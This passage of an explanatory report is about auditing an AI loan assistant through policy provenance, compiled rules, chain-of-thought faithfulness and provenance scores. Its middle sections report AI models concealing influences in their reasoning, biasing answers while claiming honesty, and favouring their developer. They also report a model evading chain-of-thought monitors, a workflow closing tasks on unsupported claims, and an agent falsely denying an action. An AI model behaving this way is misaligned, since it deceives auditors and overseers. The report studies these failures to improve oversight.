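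| Method | Expected action | Runs citing a non-governing record | Model calls after planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 3 of 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Direct retrieval | 15 of 15 | 6 | 15 |
| MATRIX, when the model flags a need for guidance | 15 of 15 | 0 | 21 |
| MATRIX, in every case | 15 of 15 | 2 | 26 |

Direct retrieval chose the expected action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited records with no authority over the case. Someone who scored only the actions would have rated it as highly as MATRIX. The model made these citation errors even though Salas had told it to reject drafts, expired waivers and research notes.

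All six errors came from the two scenarios with no governing policy. Direct retrieval cited a brand standard and an exception for internal tools to support the theme change, and a research note to support its answer on biometrics. It made no citation errors in the nine runs with a governing policy. The study is therefore evidence that a model may cite an authority where none exists, but it is weaker evidence about the bank's problem, that the assistant might confuse two versions of the same policy.

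MATRIX got a perfect result partly because the model never flagged the theme change as needing guidance, so in those three runs MATRIX did not search and had nothing to cite. When Salas made the search mandatory, the model selected an irrelevant exception in two runs and MATRIX accepted it. MATRIX also used an extra model call to judge which records applied, and Salas acknowledges that direct retrieval with a separate citation checker might do as well.

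### When the policy changes

Recorded links to a policy version also let an organisation find the work that depended on it. In Study 3, Salas began with six completed tasks for taking on a new supplier, then replaced a privacy policy with a version that changed the evidence required for one of them. MATRIX used its dependency records to find that task and repeated only that one. The comparison system had no such records, so it repeated all six as a precaution. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the comparison system repeated 18, and both finished up to date.

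The saving was sixfold because the study was designed so that the change affected only one of the six tasks. If it had affected five, the totals would have been 15 and 18. Salas also told both systems that the policy had changed, so the study doesn't test whether either would have noticed. If a link were missing, a decision based on the old policy would stay in place, which would be worse than a wasted task.

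Suppose the bank's credit committee approves version 8 while some applications are still pending. The bank should reassess those whose recommendations link to clause 4.2 of version 7, including any decline at a ratio of 1.15. It does not need to reassess an application that failed because the applicant was not a registered business. Completed decisions should keep their reference to version 7, which was in force when they were made.

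Both studies used small sets of cases that Salas wrote, and the repeated runs measure only how stable the model's output was. The studies show that the mechanism can work, but they don't measure how often it would help a real bank. Another of the project's rules, which was meant to detect incomplete files, failed on files prepared separately from the rule.

### Compiling the policy into rules

An assistant that rereads the policy for every loan risks misreading it each time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) describe an alternative developed by their company, Aethis. In their system, a language model translates the legislation into formal rules once, and conventional software applies those rules to each case.

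The model tags each rule it writes with the source clause, such as a paragraph of the British Nationality Act 1981. A program checks that the tag leads to a real passage, then stores the document, the section and a quotation. The software returns these citations with each result, so the reference comes from the rule that ran. If the model supplies no valid tag, the program uses the most similar passage, which may belong to the wrong clause. Simpson and colleagues did not measure how often the citations were right.

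Their main interest is in rules with nested exceptions. Suppose the bank required a ratio of at least 1.20 (A), unless a guarantor backed the loan (B), but did not accept a guarantor who had defaulted before (C), and let the credit committee override all of this (D). The condition for approval would compile to

A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

where ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". For an applicant with a ratio of 1.15, a guarantor who had defaulted, and no override, A is false, B and C are true, and D is false. Every part of the formula is then false, so the software declines the loan, and it will do so each time anyone runs the same case.

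Simpson and colleagues wrote 225 test cases covering two real UK immigration requirements, a fictional law on spacecraft crews, and an invented insurance policy modelled on real clauses. They gave language models the same texts and facts and asked them to decide each case, though not every model was given every test. They also wrote 20 harder insurance cases and used 949 cases from LegalBench, a public set of legal reasoning tasks.

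| Test | Compiled rules | Language models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft law, March 2026 | 68 of 68 | Claude Opus 4.6: 61; GPT-5.4: 68 |
| Spacecraft law, April 2026 | 68 of 68 | Claude Opus 4.6: 67 |
| Insurance policy, March 2026 | 58 of 58 | GPT-5.4: 56 |
| Insurance policy, enlarged, April 2026 | 74 of 74 | GPT-5.4: 74 |
| Harder insurance cases | 20 of 20 | Four configurations: 18 to 20 |
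| LegalBench | 900 of 949 | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 871; Claude Opus 4.7: 879; GPT-5.4: 595 |

The company's own tests measured accuracy as agreement with the same formal rules that the software was running, so its perfect scores show only that it executed those rules faithfully. The models' scores also changed within about six weeks, although their names stayed the same. Most of Opus 4.6's failures on the spacecraft law disappeared, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 correct answers to 60. The gap in accuracy may well keep closing, but this instability is a reason to prefer fixed rules, because a bank that tested its assistant in March could not assume it would behave the same way in April.

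LegalBench is a fairer test because the researchers didn't write its questions. A language model extracted the facts from each case, and the compiled rules then decided it. GPT-5.4's low score is due in large part to the prompt format. On one task, removing the worked examples raised its score from 83 to 143 correct answers out of 154. On six tasks that the researchers picked at random, the compiled rules' lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance. The lead was clearest on a few tasks that the researchers chose, where the rules combine several conditions.

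Simpson and colleagues state that the guarantee covers only the execution of the rules. If someone at the bank compiled the draft of version 8 by mistake, the software would apply 1.10 to every applicant and accurately cite a document that nobody had approved. Someone could also make the subtler mistake of compiling "at least 1.20" as "more than 1.20". The software would then decline an applicant with a ratio of exactly 1.20, even though the record correctly named version 7. The record therefore needs the versions of both the policy and the compiled rules, so that an auditor can compare the two.

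### From a failed check to the reason for the rule

A reference to clause 4.2 shows what the bank required but not why it chose 1.20. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to record the reason too. It adds 16 properties for checks on AI systems to the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's format for security checks. Some specify the check itself, including its measure and threshold. Others hold identifiers that link the check to the treatment it belongs to, the risk that the treatment addresses, the organisation's objective and the governing policy.

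Their example checks disparate impact, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by another's. The right-hand column shows the chain adapted to the invented loan.

| Level | Example from Cilla Ugarte and colleagues | Possible entry for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Failed check | Disparate impact of 0.65, against a minimum of 0.80 | Ratio of 1.15, against a minimum of 1.20 |
| Treatment | Reweight the training data by group | Require cash flow 20% above debt payments |
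| Risk | Gender discrimination in credit approval | A small fall in income leaves the borrower unable to pay |
| Objective | Non-discriminatory credit decisions | Keep loan losses within the board's limit |
| Policy | The "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines | Credit policy, version 7 |

An auditor reads the chain from the top row down. If the minimum seems arbitrary, the auditor can find its justification in a further property and a reference to any consultation behind it in another. The auditor can then dispute the rule as well as its application.

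In a trial of the scheme on a simple credit-scoring model trained on 1,000 German loan records, four of the five checks passed. The check on age failed with a disparate impact of 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50, and the software recorded a risk and opened an item for someone to fix. The trial shows that software can produce such records, but the paper's figures also show why the details matter. The paper justifies the minimum of 0.80 for gender by the four-fifths rule but gives no reason for the minimum of 0.50 for age. It also reports two ratios for gender, 0.818 and 0.787, one on each side of the minimum, without explaining the difference.

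The scheme was designed for checks on a model before release, so the bank would have to adapt it for individual loans. It would also have to add the version of the governing policy, which none of the 16 properties records. If the policy identifier stayed the same from version 7 to version 8, an auditor could follow every link correctly and still arrive at the wrong minimum. Putting the version into the identifier, as in CREDIT-4.2@v7, would prevent this.

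## Can a model's written reasoning serve as evidence?

A precise policy reference shows an auditor which rule should have decided the loan, but not how the assistant got from that rule to its recommendation. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. An auditor could use this text to trace how the assistant reached its recommendation, but its value as evidence depends on its faithfulness, which is whether it reflects what actually produced the output.

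### Four records of the same decision

A bank could file any of four things under "reasoning" for the invented loan.

| Record | Possible content | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | "115,000 over 100,000 is 1.15. Version 8 would allow 1.10, but it is a draft. Version 7 requires 1.20, so decline." | Look for errors and assumptions, then check them elsewhere |
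| Explanation written afterwards | "I recommended a decline because the ratio was below the minimum." | Compare the stated reason with the rest of the file |
| Provider's summary of hidden reasoning | "Compared the ratio with the policy minimum and decided to decline." | Read a condensed version of a text that the bank has never seen |
| Calculation and rule check | 115,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1.15, and 1.15 is below 1.20 | Run it again |

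A model generates each word from the text before it, so written reasoning can affect a recommendation only if it comes before the recommendation. If a loan officer asks the next day why the assistant recommended a decline, the model writes a new explanation from whatever is in the file, and the explanation may well include a sound reason that played no part in the decision.

The calculation is the only one of these records that an auditor can verify without trusting the model or its provider. An auditor who repeats it can confirm that 1.15 is below 1.20 and that version 7 therefore justified a decline, but not that the assistant relied on the ratio.

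### Testing for faithfulness

Researchers cannot read a model's real reasons directly, so they change the input and see what happens to the output:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that should not matter, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the hinted one.
4. Count how many of those cases have reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

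The faithfulness rate is the count from step 4 divided by the number of cases kept in step 3. At the bank, the hint might be a note in the file that the branch manager wants the loan approved. If the note changes 40 recommendations and the reasoning acknowledges it in 12 of them, the rate is 30%.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this design, adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, MMLU and GPQA. The hints included a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern marking one option, and improperly obtained information. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so an auditor should not treat long, careful-looking reasoning as a sign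 of faithfulness. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and extends the study.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), using 498 questions. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three automated methods of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a bank should not treat a published rate as a fixed property of a model.

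Hints of this kind have also become less useful for testing recent models. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic found Claude 4 used such hints much less often than its predecessor did. When a model ignores a hint, researchers can't check whether its reasoning discloses the hint's influence, and the reasoning may still omit other influences on the model.

### Claims of honesty in biased answers

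Betley and colleagues therefore looked for influences that come from a model's own preferences. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate on one side of a threshold would send a donation to a good cause, and an estimate on the other side would send it to a bad one. The threshold was the median of the model's estimates without the bet, so a model that ignored the bet should land on the good side half the time. The researchers ran each question with the good side above the threshold and again with it below, and calculated

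bias = 2(p − 0.5)

where p is the share of estimates on the good side. The bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which means that about 90% of their estimates fell on the good side. For GPT-5.6 it was 0.16, or 58%.

Gemini and Qwen models often wrote in their reasoning that they were aiming for the good side, while Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet. In one example, where the good side was below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 gave assurances of honesty as it moved its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. An auditor would learn more from this text by following the numbers than by believing the assurances.

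Even so, a single record cannot prove bias, since 36 million could be an honest estimate. The influence shows only across many runs. If p₀ is the share of favoured outcomes without the influence and p₁ the share with it, the researchers estimate the share of biased runs as

b = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Suppose the loan assistant recommends approval for 50 of 100 borderline applications, and for 60 of them when the file contains the manager's note. Then b = 0.10/0.50 = 0.20, so the note drove about 20 of the 60 approvals. If the written reasoning cites the note as a factor in only five of the 60, it omits the note's influence in at least 15 others, and nobody can tell which ones.

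The bet is contrived, and the researchers developed most of their tasks by trying them on Claude models first, so the results are not a ranking. A low score may also just mean that a model has weaker preferences about donations. But a more ordinary question gave a related result. When a user mentioned a possible investment and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the investment was in Anthropic, their developer, than if it was in another AI company. Their reasoning often mentioned a conflict of interest without stating whether it had affected the estimate, so the disclosure looked careful but did not help an auditor judge the estimate.

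### Influences that nobody announces

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, tested whether it matters how an influence reaches the model. They gave seven reasoning models the same irrelevant detail in two ways. In the explicit version, the prompt told the model to act on the detail and conceal that it had. In the implicit version, the prompt included the detail without any such instruction, usually as a casual remark. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning in cases where the detail had shifted the model's behaviour.

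| Task | Influence detected, explicit | Influence detected, implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices between two options | 62% | 16% |
| Ratings of essays, job candidates, patients and creative writing | 68% | 57% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions | 60% | About 19% |
| Choice of a software library for a coding task | 94% | 93% |

Secret instructions were easier to detect because the reasoning tended to repeat them. If an employee at the bank writes "approve this and don't mention that I asked", the reasoning may well show it, but it may not show the influence of a remark in the file that the owner is a friend of the branch manager. The researchers also told the monitor exactly which detail to look for, which an auditor usually doesn't know.

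For the everyday choices, the researchers told the models to base their analysis on core practical factors instead of background details. Detection of the implicit influence fell from 16% to 5%, but the details changed the models' choices almost as often as before. A bank that tries to make its loan assistant fairer by telling it to consider only financial factors could likewise make the assistant's reasoning look fairer while doing little to change its decisions.

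The loan assistant also gets most of its information from searches and database queries, and influences that arrive this way are harder to find in the reasoning. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preferences, such as a political leaning. They put identical text either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They then measured how often an answer followed the preference without the reasoning recording a decision to do so:

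UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

UAR is the rate of unverbalised adoption, CFR is the share of answers that follow the preference, and VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning states the decision to follow it. If half the answers follow a preference found in a retrieved email, and the reasoning states that decision in 60% of them, UAR is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

Unverbalised adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for preferences in the user's message in all 15 models. Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed the gap in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unverbalised adoption of the user's preferences rose. The questions were about matters of opinion, so the rates may not apply to a credit rule with a fixed minimum. Still, the results suggest that an instruction to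 "explain which sources you relied on" is a poor substitute for a log of what the search returned.

### One debt ratio, two opposite reasons

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested lending decisions with software they built to change one feature of an application and check whether the model's decision changes. A language model first reads a few applications and suggests features that might matter. The software then creates two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and asks the model under test to approve or reject each. It reports a hidden influence if decisions change significantly more often in one direction than the other, and if the reasoning cites the feature in no more than 30% of the responses from pairs where the decision changed.

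The study used 2,500 synthetic loan applications and seven models. With Claude Sonnet 4, adding one sentence about religious affiliation raised the approval rate for applicants from minority religions by 3.7 percentage points. An effect of that size would occur if, among 1,000 pairs of applications, 70 applicants were approved only with the minority affiliation and 33 only without it. In pairs where the decision changed, 12.4% of responses cited religion in their reasoning. In one pair with identical financial details, the model treated the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other, though either explanation would have looked reasonable on its own.

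Other influences were less obviously sensitive. Gemma 3 27B approved 4.4 percentage points more applications when their tone was formal, and 4.8 points more when the applicant appeared proficient in English. The researchers treat each result as a candidate for further audit rather than a finding of discrimination, because a rewritten application may differ in more than the intended feature. To test the software, they instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the software detected 85% of them.

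The models in this study date from 2025, but a bank could use the same method to test any assistant. It could rewrite the applicant's description of the business in plainer English, keep the 115,000 and 100,000 figures unchanged, and check whether the recommendation changes. A firm rule should leave little room for the recommendation to change at a ratio of 1.15. The risk that wording affects the recommendation is greater where the policy allows discretion, such as an exception for applicants with "strong prospects".

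### Reasons to keep the reasoning

The written reasoning can still reveal an error that isn't visible in the answer, such as a calculation that uses gross income instead of cash flow, or an assumption, such as "these accounts presumably cover a full year". It can also reveal an intention, as it did in most cases in the explicit versions of Duzan and Cooper Stickland's tests, despite the order to conceal it. If the loan assistant writes that the applicant passes because the draft of version 8 requires only 1.10, the bank learns that unapproved drafts are reaching the assistant and can confirm this from the search log.

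So an auditor can learn more from what the reasoning mentions than from what it leaves out. A mention of the draft gives the auditor something to check, but the lack of a mention is weak evidence that the draft had no effect.

Written reasoning is also better evidence when a model needs it to reach the answer. Duzan and Cooper Stickland split some of their details into chains of facts that a model had to connect step by step. On the everyday choices, detection rose from 12% to 51%, but the chains had to be long, with six links for most models and 15 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Written reasoning is weakest as evidence for a single step that a capable model can do without writing anything down, such as the loan's central comparison of 1.15 with 1.20.

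How much a model's written reasoning adds to the rest of a record also varies. Gema and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Luna as a monitor to score how far answers had been tailored to a user's preference, with and without access to the reasoning. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a tailored answer gets a higher score than an untailored one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With the reasoning, the monitor reached 0.71 to 0.73. The reasoning added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more from the reasoning, and did so in every condition.

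A model's written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI still monitors the reasoning but concludes that auditors also need other methods.

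### When the provider withholds the full text

Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning, or none. Suppose the loan assistant's full reasoning began by applying the draft and then switched to version 7. The summary "compared the ratio with the policy minimum" would be accurate but would omit the false start. The auditor cannot see the order of the steps, the options the model abandoned or the exact wording of its assumptions, and cannot check the summary against the original.

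A summary can also add things that are not in the full reasoning. When Betley and colleagues compared the two for Claude Opus 4.8, the full reasoning almost never acknowledged the influence of the donation, while the summaries did so more often. The summaries also sometimes left out claims of honesty, and sometimes attributed to the threshold an influence that the full text had not stated. An auditor could therefore find an admission in a summary that the model never wrote. In this case, the model would have looked less open to an auditor who had access to the full text.

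The bank also can't make up for losing the reasoning text by keeping the visible answer. In Young's experiment, a keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the visible answers. Part of the gap may reflect a difference in length, and a keyword can appear in a text that doesn't admit any influence. Still, a bank that keeps only answers would probably lose most of the clues these models leave.

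FINOS's audit tiers call for written reasoning before each tool call. When a provider hides part of that reasoning, FINOS advises organisations to document the limitation. For the loan, the note should identify the provider and model version and state that the bank holds only a summary. The tool log, retrieved passages and calculation then matter more, because the bank can capture them all without the provider's cooperation.

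### Asking the model to check itself

A bank might have the model review its own work in the hope of getting a more reliable account. Salas tested a version of this in Study 2 of MATRIX, the system that records which policies and facts each piece of work depends on. The invented task was again to take on a new supplier in six steps, including a data-processing agreement. Phi-4 drew up a plan and then reviewed it against a general checklist, which included a requirement for evidence that someone could check independently. The reviewed plan was correct in every run.

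The test then supplied six claims of completion, but the claim for the data-processing agreement lacked the required evidence. The direct workflow accepted its own unsupported claim and closed the task in 3 of 3 runs. MATRIX compared each receipt, meaning the evidence attached to a completed step, with a written definition of what that step required. It left the task open in 3 of 3 runs and listed the agreement as unfinished. In a second version of the test, MATRIX kept the failed receipt, requested the missing evidence, and closed the task only after checking the countersigned agreement that came back, again in 3 of 3 runs. The direct workflow again closed the task on the unsupported claim in every run.

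The study shows that a model can produce a good plan and a confident report even when evidence is missing, and that a simple check outside the model catches the gap if someone has defined what to look for. The comparison doesn't show that a model would miss the gap if asked to inspect the evidence, because the model reviewed its plan before the work, not its receipts afterwards. Salas also specified in advance what evidence would count, and the three runs repeat a single case.

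The outside check also has to determine the final verdict. In a later test of a separate part of the prototype, a revised response from the model bypassed the final check, and the system wrongly closed two of three deceptive runs. Salas then changed the software so that it recalculates the verdict from the receipts whenever they change.

False reports also occur outside experiments. In October 2026, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* that an OpenAI agent wrongly denied an action it had taken during an internal coding task.

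### What the bank can check, and how to label the rest

An auditor should split the reasoning into statements and treat each according to the evidence outside the text.

| Statement in the loan reasoning | Independent check | Label if the check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| "Cash flow was 115,000" | Compare it with the stored accounts | Matches source |
| "The ratio is 1.15" | Repeat the division | Recomputed |
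| "Version 7 requires 1.20" | Look up clause 4.2 in the policy register | Matches source |
| "I used the calculator" | Find the call in the tool log | Matches log |
| "An officer approved the decline" | Find the approval in the loan system | Matches log |
| "The draft did not affect my recommendation" | None for this run | Model's own account, unverified |

If a check fails, the bank should keep the statement and label it "contradicted", because the mismatch is evidence. A person or a program other than the assistant should assign the labels. The label "model's own account" should also specify whether the text came before the answer, after it or from a provider's summary, since these differ in what they can show.

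Repeated runs can make the last row somewhat stronger, much like the tests that remove or alter a cited document. If the bank runs the application 100 times with the draft in the search results and 100 times without it, and the recommendations are the same throughout, it can attach that result to the statement. The result describes how the assistant tends to behave with this file but doesn't verify the original run.

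The bank can also have a program carry out some of the steps that the model would otherwise work through in text. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into code, which a computer then runs to get the answer. If the assistant's recommendation on the ratio came from a program that divides 115,000 by 100,000 and compares the result with 1.20, the program would be a faithful record of that step, because it produced the result. As with compiled policy rules, someone would still have to check that the program contained the right minimum. The method doesn't extend to open-ended judgements, such as whether the applicant's business has strong prospects. For those, the bank would have only the model's account and whatever evidence the loan officer could find to support it.

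## How can missing provenance lower a composite score?

A bank that has checked each part of a loan record may want to summarise the results as a composite score, a single number that combines several measured qualities of an output. It could use the score to compare two assistants, follow one assistant over a year, or stop weak recommendations before they reach an applicant. If provenance is one of those qualities, a gap in the record should lower the score, but the size of the drop depends on the chosen formula.

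The provenance part of the score is completeness, P, with a weight for each required element in case some matter more than others:

P = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of element i, and cᵢ is 1 if the element is present and passes its check, and 0 otherwise. The sums cover only the elements that apply to the decision.

Suppose the bank requires five elements for the invented loan: sourced inputs, the retrieved passages, the calculation, the policy version applied, and the human review. The first three pass and the last two are missing. With equal weights, P = 3/5, or 0.60. If the bank gave the policy version a weight of 3 and every other element a weight of 1, the same record would have P = 3/7, or about 0.43.

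### Four ways to combine provenance with quality

Let Q be the score for everything else the bank cares about, such as accuracy and clarity, and suppose the recommendation to decline has a Q of 0.90. The bank could combine Q and P in at least four ways.

| Rule | Formula | Loan (P = 0.60) | Full record (P = 1) | Empty record (P = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.85Q + 0.15P | 0.855 | 0.915 | 0.765 |
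| Subtraction | Q − 0.5(1 − P) | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Multiplication | Q × P | 0.54 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Gate | Q if P is at least 0.80, otherwise fail | Fail | 0.90 | Fail |

Missing provenance barely lowers the weighted average. A recommendation with no provenance still scores 0.765, which many people would read as fairly good. The rules can also rank outputs differently. A second recommendation that is slightly worse (Q = 0.80) but has a full provenance record scores 0.83 under the weighted average, below the loan's 0.855. Each of the other rules ranks it above the loan.

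A weighted average is defensible when strength in one quality can make up for weakness in another. A team choosing between two prototypes might accept poorer records from the more accurate one because the team can improve the logging later. That reasoning doesn't apply to a decision the bank is about to send to an applicant.

Subtraction lowers the score by the same amount for each missing element, however good the recommendation is. This is appropriate if a loan officer needs about the same time to recover a missing element whether the recommendation is good or bad. The bank would have to justify the factor of one-half, ideally by measuring the time its officers spend. It would also need to set a minimum score of zero, since a Q of 0.30 and a P of 0.20 would otherwise give −0.10.

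Multiplication makes sense if an output is worthless unless the bank can defend it. If P were the probability that the recommendation survives a challenge, Q × P would be its expected value. But P is the share of fields present, and a record with 60% of its fields does not therefore have a 60% chance of surviving a challenge. Multiplication also doesn't treat any field as essential. A record that lacks only the policy version has a P of 0.80 and scores 0.72, although an auditor could not check the loan's most important rule.

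A gate is right for a requirement that no other quality can offset. Its weakness is that a tiny difference in P at the threshold changes the result completely. The gate in the table also has the same fault as multiplication, because a record that lacks only the policy version reaches 0.80 and passes. The bank can fix this by setting gates on individual elements, so that a recommendation without a policy version fails whatever else its record contains.

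Nian and colleagues use separate gates of this kind to define an auditable run, but they leave out the time it takes to detect a violation, the average length of the responsibility chains, and the cost of verifying the record. These measures show how burdensome an audit would be, and a slow audit is still possible. A bank could likewise track some measures without letting them block a loan.

### A published score with a gate

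Ahuja's (2026) *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* combines a weighted average with a gate. Companies raise money in capital markets by selling bonds and shares. Ahuja, who works in investment banking, designed the score for documents used in these markets, such as tables of bond terms and company profiles. A reviewer scores each document from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions. The default weights depend on the task, and three of the five sets are as follows.

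| Dimension | Extracting terms | Retrieving evidence | Comparison and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Evidence traceability | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Numerical consistency | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Workflow completeness | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Source discipline (no unsupported additions) | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Decision usefulness | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Reviewability | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

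For high-stakes regulated work, Ahuja recommends an overall score of at least 4.0 with no dimension below 3.

Suppose a table of bond terms gets a 5 on six dimensions and a 1 for traceability, which means that a reader cannot trace most of its claims to a source. Under the extraction weights, the average is

0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 1 = 4.40

The average of 4.40 is well above 4.0, so the document fails only because of the minimum of 3. Even a 0 for traceability would leave an average of 4.25. The retrieval weights count traceability twice as much, so the same seven scores would average 3.80 and fail even without a minimum. The invented loan example probably belongs under comparison and reasoning because it compares a ratio with a limit, and the average there would again be 4.40.

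Ahuja tested the score on 104 outputs from four models across five tasks. Four language models judged the outputs, including two of the models being tested. With the seven dimensions weighted equally, the average scores across all four judges were 4.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.30 for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.09 for GPT-5.5 and 3.15 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The minimum of 3 affects these results through decision usefulness, not traceability. Opus and Sonnet met the overall threshold on company profiles, with averages of 4.00 and 4.05 from the main judge, but each scored 2.67 on decision usefulness. Although Llama averaged below 3 on traceability in two tasks, its overall averages there were 2.51 and 2.33, so it would have failed anyway. The document with perfect scores everywhere except traceability is therefore a good test of the formula, but the published averages don't show how often such documents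 occur.

### When the judges disagree

All four judges put Llama last, but they agreed on little else. Ahuja compared how each pair of judges ranked the 20 combinations of model and task, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Pair of judges | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 | 0.66 |
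| GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.03 |

The two judges that agree most closely both come from Anthropic, so a bank that used only those two would have seen near-perfect agreement and might have concluded that the score was reliable.

GPT-5.5 was also a stricter judge than Sonnet. It gave scores about 0.7 points lower on average, so a document that got 4.4 from Sonnet might get 3.7 from GPT-5.5 and fail. Ahuja advises readers to use the scores only for comparisons within a single judge, which is sensible but hard to reconcile with a fixed pass mark of 4.0. A bank would have to set a separate pass mark for each judge, preferably by checking its scores against the decisions of human reviewers, whom this study did not include.

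The software also cut every document to about 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the test mostly covered the opening pages of long filings. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so the ranking of the four models is out of date. The pass mark will remain a problem as long as language models do the judging.

### Counting sources without rewarding padding

If a score rises with the number of citations, an assistant can raise it by adding irrelevant ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, propose a measure called Provenance Density that tries to prevent this. They designed it for readers of AI-written text, who would see it as an indicator beside the text. In slightly simplified notation, it is

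D = (1 − I) × tanh[(1/β) Σ_c (Σ_s w(s, c))^λ]

w(s, c) = reputation of s × (match between s and c)³

The inner sum covers the sources s found for one claim c, and the outer sum covers all claims. Reputation is 1.0 for sites such as government pages and major news outlets, 0.1 for sites such as Reddit, and 0.5 for the rest. The match is the share of the claim's keywords that appear in the search result. Tanh keeps the score below 1 and rises more slowly as evidence accumulates. Zhang and colleagues set β to 5, so that one source cannot produce a high score, and λ to 1.2, which favours several good sources for one claim over the same evidence spread across several claims. I is the share of contradictory pairs among five answers the model generates to the same question, so an unstable answer scores low however many sources it has.

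The cube is the main defence against padding. A source that matches half the keywords counts for 0.5³, or 0.125. Three such sources from reputable sites add up to 0.375, and if the model's answers are consistent, the score is

tanh(0.375^1.2 / 5) ≈ 0.06

One reputable source that matches every keyword scores tanh(1/5), or about 0.20. Without the cube, the three weak sources would add up to 1.5 and score about 0.31, more than the reputable one.

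This protects against padding with citations but not against padding with claims, because the formula adds up the claims without dividing by their number. Suppose the loan assistant makes three relevant claims, each with one perfect source. The score is tanh(3/5), or about 0.54. Another answer lists nine trivial facts about the applicant, such as its address and date of registration, each with a perfect source, and then states a minimum ratio with no source. It scores tanh(9/5), or about 0.95. The minimum ratio decides the loan, but leaving it unsourced does not reduce the total earned by the trivial facts. A bank could fix this by dividing by the number of claims, or by scoring only the claims on which the decision depends.

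The keywords cause another problem for lending, because the software extracts only capitalised words and so doesn't compare numbers. A claim that the Credit Policy requires 1.20 would perfectly match a passage from the unapproved draft that contains the words "Credit Policy" but gives 1.10.

In their own audit of 200 answers, Zhang and colleagues found that the evidence part of the formula could not identify false answers. On the measure used in the monitoring studies, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the evidence part scored 0.47, the consistency part 0.60 and the whole formula 0.54. Popular misconceptions have plenty of sources, so a false answer can have as much apparent support as a true one.

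Readers still trust the indicator. In a study with 81 participants, the researchers also set the indicator by hand so that it was always right. Participants rated true passages 8.08 out of 10 and invented ones 3.93. Without the indicator, they could not tell the two apart. A correct score could therefore be very useful to readers, but their reliance on it also means that a wrong score could do a lot of harm.

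### An average can hide the worst group

A bank will probably average its scores over many decisions, which can hide a problem in one group. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a system that checked 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud. Pathak found that 23% of the system's decisions lacked an adequate explanation, but the figure was 62% for transactions above $10,000, where the regulatory risk was greatest.

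The same lesson applies to loan records. Suppose completeness averages 0.97 for 900 approvals and 0.60 for 100 declines. The overall average of 0.93 looks good, but the applicants most likely to complain have the least complete records. The bank should apply its threshold to declines separately, and perhaps to each branch and type of loan.

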